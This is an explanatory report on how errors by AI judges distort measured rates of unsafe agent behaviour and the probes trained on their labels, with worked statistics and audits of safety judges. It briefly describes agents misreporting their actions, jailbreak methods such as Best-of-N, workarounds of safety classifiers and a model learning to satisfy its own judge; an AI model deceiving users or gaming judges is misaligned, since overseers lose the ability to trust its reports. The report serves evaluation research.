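# How errors by AI judges distort measured rates of unsafe behaviour and the probes trained on their labels

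## What an AI judge measures and how its errors are described

A safety evaluation puts an AI model through tasks or conversations and counts how often the model behaves harmfully. Developers use these counts to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to ship with it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

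Occasionally, a short program can decide which cases count as harmful. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. Fifty of its tasks test whether an agent clicks on a planted pop-up, which a program can check from the click coordinates. Most harmful behaviour is harder to identify. Deciding whether an agent misled its user about what it had done, for example, takes reading and some judgement. Human readers remain the standard, but Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, describe human evaluation as expensive, slow and often impractical.

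Evaluators have another language model, the judge, read most of the responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, call this a cheap, scalable alternative to human evaluation. The practice is now standard, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observes that evaluators often treat the judge's raw output as a direct measurement, without correcting it or giving a margin of error.

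### What the judge receives

In the simplest arrangement the judge receives one response and one rule. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) works this way: each item is a user's query, a model's response and a particular violation, and the judge labels the response as an instance of that violation or not. (Some evaluators instead show a judge two responses and ask which is better. That yields a win rate, and this text leaves it aside.)

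The natural unit for judging an agent is the run, the complete record of its actions, tool calls and outputs on a task. In *Risky-Bench* (2026) the judge, GPT-4.1, receives the whole log, including what each tool returned, and labels it safe or unsafe. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) includes one judge that receives the full record and another that receives only the agent's current step, or that step and up to two before it. A judge that sees at most three steps cannot connect a file the agent opened early on with an email it sent much later.

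Evaluators also differ on whether an action that the system blocked can count as unsafe. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), only actions that the agent executed can make a run unsafe. The judge prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) treats a denied call as an attempt if the operation itself was unauthorised. The same blocked action could therefore be labelled safe in one study and unsafe in the other without either judge making a mistake.

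A judge's verdict can change with the rest of its prompt, even when the model and the rule stay the same. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge a response that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin. The judge found a violation when it checked a rule against regulated advice on its own, but none when it checked a long ruleset containing the same rule. An error rate therefore applies to a judge model together with its prompt and rules, and an evaluator who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

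### What evaluators do with the verdicts

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used one AI judge's verdicts to measure each model's deception rate, compare the models, and train probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations. The researchers ran nine models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping. Each task included some pressure that might tempt the agent to misreport what it had done. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each run three times, and a verdict needed two matching votes. The published deception rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

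A published rate also depends on how the evaluator treats cases the judge could not settle. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge reached a verdict on 405 of the 477 runs and found 7 deceptive, a rate of 1.7% that excludes the other 72 runs. If all 72 had been deceptive, the rate would have been 16.6% of all 477 runs. That is an extreme assumption, but Zhang and colleagues are right to print the number of decided runs beside each rate.

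Developers make similar comparisons before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, this kind of audit uses one model to play out scenarios with the target and a separate judge model to score its behaviour. The system card also reports that workarounds of safety classifiers and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions monitored inside the company. Much of the behaviour that safety evaluators care about is rare, and this causes most of the problems with AI judges.

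### The unsafe rate, the flag rate and the human label

The evaluator wants to know the unsafe rate, θ, which is the share of cases that are unsafe by the human standard. The flag rate, p, is the share of cases that the judge flags as unsafe. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, Z = 1 when a case is truly unsafe and Ẑ = 1 when the judge flags it, so θ = Pr(Z = 1) and p = Pr(Ẑ = 1). An evaluator who runs a judge over 10,000 cases and reports the share flagged has estimated p. Judging another 90,000 cases would make that estimate more precise but would not correct any difference between p and θ.

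The human reference label is the verdict on a single case against which an evaluator checks the judge. Usually only a small subset of cases has one, and it can be wrong. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of human annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% of items, and annotators agreed with the judge nearly as often, on 86.7%. On trivia answers, where right and wrong are clearer, Thakur and colleagues found that individual annotators matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Disagreement on one item in nine does little harm if half the responses are violations, but similar disagreement could obscure the rate being measured if only 2% are.

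Sometimes the reference label comes from another AI model rather than a person. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, assessing its own conversations, flagged 78% of those that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier rather than the share of harmful conversations detected, and it does not count harmful conversations that both missed.

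### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 agent runs, of which 200 (2%) are truly unsafe. The judge flags 170 of the unsafe runs and 490 of the 9,800 safe ones. Later sections return to this example.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Truly safe | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

The rows show how the judge labels unsafe and safe runs. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags, 170/200 = 0.85. Specificity is the share of safe runs that it does not flag, 9,310/9,800 = 0.95. Youden's J is their sum minus one, or 0.80. This equals the share of unsafe runs flagged minus the share of safe runs flagged, 85% minus 5%. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that flags 30% of runs at random has sensitivity 0.30 and specificity 0.70, so its J is 0.

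The columns show how far each verdict can be trusted. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are truly unsafe, 170/660, or 26%. The miss share is the share of unflagged runs that are truly unsafe, 30/9,340, or 0.3%. The judge wrongly flags only one safe run in twenty, but there are 49 safe runs for every unsafe one, so about three in four flags are false alarms.

The column measures, precision and the miss share, change with how common unsafe behaviour is. If the same judge graded 10,000 runs of which half were unsafe, it would flag 4,250 unsafe runs and 250 safe ones. Precision would rise to 94% and the miss share to 14%, while sensitivity and specificity would stay the same. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, criticise precision as a way of choosing between judges because of this dependence, and for that purpose the criticism is reasonable. But when the flags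 are used to train a probe, the evaluator needs to know precision at the actual unsafe rate. At that rate, 490 of the 660 "unsafe" training examples would be safe runs.

This report always treats "unsafe" as the positive class. Lee and colleagues and Fiedler treat "correct" as positive, which swaps sensitivity and specificity, so readers of the original papers will need to check which class each one uses. Precision can't be converted by a simple swap. If "safe" were the positive class, this judge's precision would be 9,310/9,340, or 99.7%.

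### Why percent agreement misleads

Many papers summarise a judge by how often it agrees with humans. In the example, the judge agrees on 170 + 9,310 runs, or 94.8%. A judge that never flags anything would score higher, at 98%, because it agrees with humans on all 9,800 safe runs, even though its verdicts carry no information and its J is 0.

The flag rate can differ from the unsafe rate by at most the share of cases on which the judge and humans disagree. At 94.8% agreement, that is 5.2 percentage points. An error that large would be tolerable for a behaviour that occurs in 40% of runs, but here it is more than twice the unsafe rate.

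A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if judge and human labelled independently, each at their own usual rate. The never-flagging judge gets κ = 0, as it should. The example judge has 94.8% agreement, but c is 0.917, so κ is only 0.38. κ was also well below raw agreement in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which compares judges with each other. The pair that agreed most often matched on 89.4% of verdicts with κ = 0.61, and the pair that agreed least often matched on 70.4% with κ = 0.23.

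Kappa falls as one class becomes rare, a weakness that Collot and colleagues also raise. The example judge would have κ = 0.80 on the half-unsafe set, against 0.38 on the original runs, with no change in the judge. A kappa from a balanced test set is therefore a poor predictor of kappa in a deployment where violations are rare.

Collot and colleagues recommend J instead, or balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges identically. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled examples are violations. Judge A has sensitivity 0.76 and specificity 0.85, and Judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B scores higher on plain accuracy, the percent agreement with the reference label, by 0.90 to 0.85, but A scores higher on J, by 0.61 to 0.49. In 100,000 simulated contests to find the judge that best ranked five models by violation rate, choosing by balanced accuracy succeeded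 75.2% of the time and choosing by accuracy 67.5%. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn from between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were very poor, and the result is weaker evidence about choosing between two decent judges of a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time.

### Bias, standard error and coverage

Filling in the full table above would take 10,000 human labels, so in practice people label only a subset, and the evaluator uses those labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

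Bias is the average error of an estimate over many repeats of the whole study. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies by chance across those repeats. Larger samples shrink the standard error but usually do not reduce bias that comes from the judge.

When unsafe behaviour is rare, standard errors can be large even in a large sample. A random subset of 1,000 runs would contain only about 20 unsafe ones. If the judge flags 17 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 0.85, with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20), or about 0.08. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this chance variation. The textbook version extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives 0.69 to 1.01. Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, which suggests that the textbook formula is unreliable with so few cases.

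The 95% is the intervals' coverage, meaning that over many repeated studies they should contain the true value 95% of the time. Researchers usually check this by simulation, as Fiedler does. They fix the true value, generate data many times and count how many intervals contain it. An interval can have excellent coverage of the wrong quantity. In the example, the flag rate is 6.6%, and the textbook interval from 10,000 runs is about 6.1% to 7.1%. Over repeated studies, such intervals would contain p about 95% of the time but would almost never contain the true unsafe rate of 2%.

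### Probes and AUROC

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe takes such a list, h, and computes a score from it, usually a weighted sum:

s = w · h + b

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two methods, both of which rely entirely on the labels to identify which examples show the behaviour. The first subtracts the average activations of the examples labelled as not showing the behaviour from the average activations of those labelled as showing it, and uses the result as w. The second, logistic regression, converts the score s to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match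 the labels as closely as possible.

In the AgentDecept study, Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regression probes. They replayed the recorded runs through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used activations from its layer 27 rather than from the agent that produced the runs. Each probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the run's score is the highest token score.

Probes are usually summarised by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. The AgentDecept probe for outright false claims reached 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative runs. But a monitor needs a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most unsafe cases when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. With the threshold set for false alarms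 on 1% of neutral turns, the same probe caught 7 of the 37 positive runs, and at 2% it caught 21.

Those 37 positives are also runs that Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled as false claims. The 0.979 therefore measures how well the probe reproduces that judge's verdicts, and a probe that learned some of the judge's mistakes would score higher for repeating them.

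## How judge errors bias a reported unsafe rate

The example judge flags 6.6% of runs when only 2% are unsafe. The size and direction of the gap between a flag rate and the unsafe rate depend on the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and the unsafe rate itself.

### From the unsafe rate to the flag rate

Every flag falls on either an unsafe run or a safe one. Unsafe runs make up a share θ of the total, and the judge flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. Safe runs make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives the flag rate:

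p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out the second product and collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

The bracket multiplying θ is Youden's J, so:

p = θJ + (1 − specificity)

In the example, this is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.066. Lee and colleagues derive the same relationship for accuracy scores. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives it for attack success rates, which measure how often an attack gets a model to comply with a harmful request.

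If the true unsafe rate θ is zero, the flag rate is still 1 − specificity. The example judge would flag 5% of a perfectly safe agent's runs as unsafe.

At one particular unsafe rate the two kinds of error cancel. Setting p equal to θ and solving gives this crossing point:

θ* = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

The example judge's crossing point is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The bias at any other unsafe rate is:

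p − θ = (1 − J)(θ* − θ)

The flag rate overstates the true unsafe rate when that rate is below 25% and understates it when it is above 25%. A true rate of 2% is reported as 6.6%, and a true rate of 50% is reported as 45%. At exactly 25%, in 10,000 runs, the judge would miss 375 unsafe runs and wrongly flag 375 safe ones, so the reported rate would be right even though 750 verdicts were wrong.

The crossing point depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. Lee and colleagues plot a judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and fails 10% of correct ones. If incorrect answers are the positive class, this judge has a sensitivity of 0.70, a specificity of 0.90, and the same 25% crossing point as the example judge. But its J is 0.60, so at a true rate of 2% its bias is 9.2 points, twice the example judge's.

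For rare behaviour, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If the example judge caught every unsafe run and kept its specificity of 0.95, its flag rate would rise from 6.6% to 6.9%, further from the true rate of 2%. Raising specificity to 0.99 instead would bring the flag rate down to 2.7%. With sensitivity still at 0.85, specificity would have to be about 0.997 for the flag rate to match the true rate.

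A very low flag rate is therefore some evidence of high specificity. In the AgentDecept study, Zhang and colleagues' judge found no deception by Claude Opus 5. A judge with specificity 0.95 would have less than a 1% chance of flagging none of 100 safe runs, so this judge's specificity on that agent's runs was probably well above 0.95. We can infer much less about how much deception the judge missed.

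### More runs do not help

The table gives the textbook 95% interval around the example's flag rate of 6.6% for different numbers of runs.

| Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% to 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% to 8.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.1% to 7.1% |
| 100,000 | 6.4% to 6.8% |

With 100 runs, the interval is wide enough that it would contain the true 2% in about two thirds of repeated studies. With 1,000 runs, it would almost never contain the true rate, even though the larger study looks more trustworthy.

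*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows the same thing in simulations of judges with equal sensitivity and specificity, between 0.6 and 0.8. Confidence intervals around the raw rate had very low coverage except when the true rate was 50%, where false positives and false negatives cancel out for any judge whose two error rates are equal. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) studies the related problem of ranking models from many judges' comparisons. When the statistical model wrongly treated all judges as equally reliable, coverage got worse as the number of comparisons grew.

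### Comparing two agents

Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two agents, A and B. Subtracting one flag rate from the other cancels the 1 − specificity term:

p(A) − p(B) = J × (θ(A) − θ(B))

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives this for changes to AI products and treats it as the benign case, because every difference shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign. As long as J is positive, the judge ranks the agents correctly on average.

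Judge errors distort percentage reductions more than absolute differences. Suppose a developer's fix halves an agent's unsafe rate from 4% to 2%, and the flag rate falls from 8.2% to 6.6%. The measured difference is 1.6 points instead of 2, but the fix seems to cut unsafe behaviour by only about a fifth. A further fix that reduced the unsafe rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, would move the flag rate from 6.6% to 5.2% and also look like a cut of about a fifth. The distortion is much smaller when unsafe behaviour is common. A fall from 80% to 40% would show up as a fall from 69% to 37%, which is still nearly half.

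The judge's errors also make improvements harder to detect. With perfect labels, a developer would need about 1,140 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of finding the drop from 4% to 2% statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With this judge's flags, the developer would need about 4,200 runs of each. The extra runs make the real drop easier to detect, but the developer would still underestimate its size.

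All this assumes that the judge stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change a score even if the responses stay the same. In the example, if specificity rose from 0.95 to 0.967 between two evaluations, the measured rate for an agent whose true rate stayed at 4% would fall from 8.2% to 6.6%, exactly as if the fix had worked. Even an unchanged judge can err differently on the two agents, which is covered in a later section.

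### Unsafe in any of k attempts

Many evaluations give an agent or an attacker several attempts at each task and count the task as unsafe if the judge flags any attempt. This is common in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse.

If the judge wrongly flags a safe attempt with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in k attempts is:

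1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.05 and k = 10, this is 40%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that even a judge with a 1% false-flag rate would mark 39.5% of tasks as unsafe over 50 attempts if every response were safe.

Real unsafe behaviour also accumulates over attempts. The table compares a perfectly safe agent with one that is unsafe in 2% of attempts on every task.

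| Attempts per task | Safe agent: tasks flagged | 2% agent: tasks truly unsafe | 2% agent: tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 49% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% | 97% |

With 50 attempts, the flag rate for the safe agent is almost the same as for one that behaves unsafely on nearly two thirds of tasks. With 10 attempts, the judge's sensitivity for whole tasks is 0.91 and its specificity is 0.60, so its J falls from 0.80 to 0.51, even though it judges individual attempts as well as before. Nguyen and colleagues rightly recommend that evaluators check the judge on the complete procedure, including any step that picks or combines responses.

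The 40% is an upper estimate because it assumes that false flags are independent, which is unlikely. If some feature of a task misleads the judge, it may wrongly flag all ten attempts at that task and none at others. If the task alone determined the error, a safe agent's reported unsafe rate would stay at 5% however many attempts it had. The real figure lies between 5% and 40%, and an evaluator cannot work it out from the judge's error rate on single attempts.

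Nguyen and colleagues also show how much the number of attempts can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B. In their main benchmark, the model scored 0% under both keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and a Qwen3 judge with a written rubric. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the judge. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Without human labels, it is unclear how much of the 50% was real, but the keyword figure is hard to believe.

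Even with a perfect judge, changing the number of attempts changes what the rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for an older one. Success for the new attack could come from any of 392 responses per request, while the older attack had only one response. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, it has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

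### Keeping the worst-scoring output

Some procedures have the judge score every output and keep only the one it rates most harmful. An output can get the top score by being very harmful or by drawing a large error from the judge, so picking the top score selects partly for error. This is an instance of the optimizer's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its expected size when evaluation noise is the only source of error:

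overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is how many standard deviations above average the highest of k scores tends to be. For ten normally distributed scores, κ is about 1.54. If half the variation in harmfulness scores were judge error, the highest-scoring of ten outputs would on average look 0.77 standard deviations more harmful than it really was.

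*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that reward outputs the judge wrongly rates as harmful, although neither is designed to fool it. Best-of-N makes random character-level changes to a request, generates up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one the judge rates most likely to be harmful. GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's scores to guide its search for prompts.

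Using a second model for the final decision helps only if its mistakes differ from the first model's. When Chouldechova and colleagues used one classifier to pick the response and another to decide whether it was harmful, the success rate was only modestly lower than when one classifier did both. Huang and colleagues had trained the two classifiers in the same way on similar data, so the classifiers may well have made some of the same errors.

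Selecting in the opposite direction, for outputs the judge approves, hides failures. In Zhou's (2026) *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a Qwen3-4B model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from 35% to 9%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, this inflation did not appear. The study tested maths errors rather than unsafe behaviour, but a developer who trains an agent to satisfy a safety judge faces the same risk. The judge's sensitivity may fall during training, so an error rate measured beforehand would no longer apply.

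### Multiplying by precision

One popular fix is to multiply the flag rate by the judge's precision. Schwinn and colleagues use it to correct attack success rates, and Gao (2026) recommends in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that papers report the adjusted rate beside the raw one.

The product is the share of all cases that are both flagged and truly unsafe:

p × precision = θ × sensitivity

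Multiplying the raw rate by the share of flags that are correct removes the false flags, but it still leaves out the unsafe runs that the judge missed. In the example, 6.6% × 0.258 gives 1.7%, which is much closer to the true rate of 2% than the raw rate is. The result is still too low because the judge missed 15% of the unsafe runs.

The fix fails when a judge misses many harmful responses. Gao compared four judges with the majority verdicts of human annotators on 596 model responses. His figures imply that 270 of the responses (45.3%) were harmful, and they are enough to calculate the rate each judge would have reported.

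| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Raw flag rate | Multiplied by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.810 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.940 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.889 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction removes most of the error for the classifier, which rarely misses harm. It makes the estimate worse for the other three, because their flag rates were already too low and multiplying by precision lowers them further. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix missed cases. An evaluator who reports the corrected rate should call it a lower estimate and give the sensitivity with it.

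Precision also has to be measured on the evaluation being corrected. The example judge has 94% precision on the half-unsafe set. Using that figure to correct the original runs would give an unsafe rate of 6.2%, barely different from the reported rate.

Part of the appeal is that precision is cheap to measure, since humans need to label only flagged cases. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that an initial judge had flagged, reasoning that most attack attempts fail and that labelling them all would use up the budget on obvious refusals. That is sensible for finding false alarms, but it leaves missed cases out of sight. The full accounting is:

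θ = p × precision + (1 − p) × miss share

In the example, the second term adds the missing 0.3 points. Estimating it requires labelling some of the cases the judge did not flag, and only about one in 311 of those is unsafe. A later section explains how to account for missed cases by inverting the formula for p instead.

### Random and systematic error

A judge may give different verdicts when an evaluator runs it several times on the same case. The part of its error that varies between runs is random, and the rest is systematic.

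Suppose the example judge's errors were random, so that on every call it had a 5% chance of flagging any safe run and a 15% chance of missing any unsafe one. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts would cut false flags to 0.7% and misses to 6%, and the flag rate would fall from 6.6% to 2.6%. If the judge instead always flagged the same 5% of safe runs and missed the same 15% of unsafe ones, the flag rate would stay at 6.6% however many verdicts were combined.

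Taking a majority vote on each run reduces the bias. If the evaluator instead ran the judge three times over the whole set and averaged the three flag rates, the reported unsafe rate would still be about 6.6%, even if the judge's errors were purely random. When 98% of runs are safe, random errors create far more false flags than misses, so the two do not cancel out across runs.

The share of a judge's error that is random varies widely. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files. For 774 runs in which the agent had not opened every file, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had disclosed this. It gave the same verdict in all eight repeats on 91.1% of runs, and the reported rates moved by less than a percentage point. Verdicts were less stable in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026),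 where a single verdict matched the majority of 50 repeats 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement with that majority took about three votes on average, and reaching 95% took 11.

Both studies compare a judge with itself. Smyth and colleagues' result is good evidence that random error had little effect on their rates, but a judge that misread the same kind of disclosure every time would also give unanimous verdicts. Similarly, the three votes per run in AgentDecept reduce the effect of unstable verdicts on its deception rates but don't correct consistent mistakes.

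Studies that compared repeated votes with human labels have mostly found that the errors persist. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between two responses. For Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors on repeated votes was at least 0.94. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five.

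Using different models as judges helps more, though less than the number of judges suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges, which means they provide only as much evidence as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the equivalent number was 2.9. Schwinn and colleagues likewise found that the average of several safety judges' scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings.

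Zhou tried a stricter panel, which accepted a maths answer only if judges from three model families all did. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the trained model produced. Changing the procedure worked much better than adding judges. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. This remedy requires a question the judge can answer for itself, and it often can't do that when the question is whether an agent behaved safely.

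## What audits against human labels have found

An audit compares a judge's verdicts with human labels for the same cases. Results from published audits of safety judges range from over 96% agreement to barely better than chance. Some of this spread reflects real differences between judges, but much of it comes from how researchers chose cases and defined agreement.

### Single responses

The 596 responses in Gao's audit came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and many models' responses to them. Three people had labelled each response. One of the four judges was HarmBench's own classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to judge such responses. The other three were small general-purpose models, which Gao prompted to say, yes or no, whether a response complied with the harmful request.

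The figures in the previous section, with about 270 harmful responses and 326 harmless ones, also imply each judge's specificity. The last column below shows the share of responses each judge would label harmful if only 2% truly were and its error rates stayed the same.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Flag rate if 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 17.6% |
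| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.7% |

The classifier has by far the highest J, but it would overstate a 2% rate almost ninefold because it wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses. Qwen2.5-7B misses five in six harmful responses, yet it would come closest to the true rate because its false flags would partly offset its misses. Nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. An evaluator who picked the judge with the most plausible-looking rate would therefore pick one that misses most harmful responses.

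The prompted models could probably do better. Gao did not tune their prompts, and the judges saw only the first 512 tokens of each response, so they could not catch harm that came later. The classifier had an advantage because HarmBench's developers validated it on this same set. The low sensitivities are good evidence that a small model with an untuned prompt can fail badly, but weak evidence about larger judges.

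*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a much larger audit and reaches a harsher conclusion. Schwinn and colleagues put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, either directly or with one of several attack methods. Human labellers scored 6,642 responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rechecked 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels in them.

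They then tested four judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. JailJudge, another of the four, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have made it reliable.

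The same HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's responses. Much of the gap probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose responses for labelling. People labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already rated as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the gap to unfamiliar attacks, models and topics, but Gao's set also covered many attacks and models.

This removes the easy cases. Suppose a judge correctly passes 900 plain refusals and wrongly flags 50 of 100 harmless but confusing responses. Its specificity is 0.95 on all 1,000, but only 0.50 on the 100 that remain after a first judge has filtered out the refusals. The near-chance result therefore shows that a second judge added almost nothing when checking a first judge's flags. It does not show how these judges perform on everything a model writes. A later section returns to the problem of labelling only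 flagged cases.

The paper also makes a mistake in describing its labelled set. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when the counts imply the reverse. The error is almost certainly in the percentages. According to the paper, the number of responses falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, so the top three scores, which count as harmful, could make up at most 60% of the total.

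On the corrected reading, StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of the responses it flagged. This figure depends on the mix of attacks and models in the set, but because people labelled the flagged responses directly, it is strong evidence that the judge inflated attack success rates. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

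Accuracy also varied with the requested behaviour. When Schwinn and colleagues kept only the 41 requests that judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%. They picked those requests using the same human labels they measured accuracy against, so part of the improvement is due to chance.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) studies how the time frame and language of a request affect a model's safety. Two experts labelled 270 responses, and the automated judge matched them on 234 (86.7%). The judge missed 26 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper reports these errors as a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, and describes the judge as rarely too strict. These rates can mislead because both are shares of all 270 responses, whereas a false negative rate is normally a share of the unsafe responses and a false positive rate a share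 of the safe ones.

The paper also gives the judge's precision, 94.4%, which implies that about 195 of the responses were unsafe and 75 were safe. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe responses (a sensitivity of 0.87) and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones (a specificity of 0.87).

The paper concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds. This is true of the labelled sample, in which about 72% of responses were unsafe and the judge flagged 66%. But if the judge misses unsafe responses at the same rate as it wrongly flags safe ones, the same errors would make the published rate too high for any model or type of request with a true rate below 50%.

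### Agent runs and longer conversations

In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 judge whether agents carried out long tasks safely. Two researchers on the project labelled 216 runs, 72 from each of three agents, without seeing DeepSeek-R1's verdicts. The runs covered nine kinds of risk. The researchers agreed with each other on 210 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 matched their verdict on 202 of those, or 96.2%.

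This is among the best results in the agent audits. One likely reason is that the judge and the researchers used the same written criterion for each task, which left less room for interpretation. Chen and colleagues also left out the six runs on which the researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. If all six counted against the judge, agreement would be 93.5%.

The paper does not report how many of the eight mismatches were misses and how many were false flags, so its data only put limits on the judge's error rates. The judge's published verdicts for the three agents suggest that it called roughly two thirds of the sampled runs unsafe. Sensitivity was therefore about 0.95 if every mismatch was a miss, and specificity was about 0.90 if every mismatch was a false flag. In the second case, the judge would report a true unsafe rate of 2% as nearly 12%.

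Human labellers agreed much less often in the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* audit (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 judged runs in which a simulated user spent up to four turns pressing an agent to do something it should not. Four students worked in two pairs, and both members of a pair labelled each of their runs independently. The two members gave the same label to 128 of 160 runs (80%). GPT-5.4 matched 250 of the 320 individual labels (78.1%).

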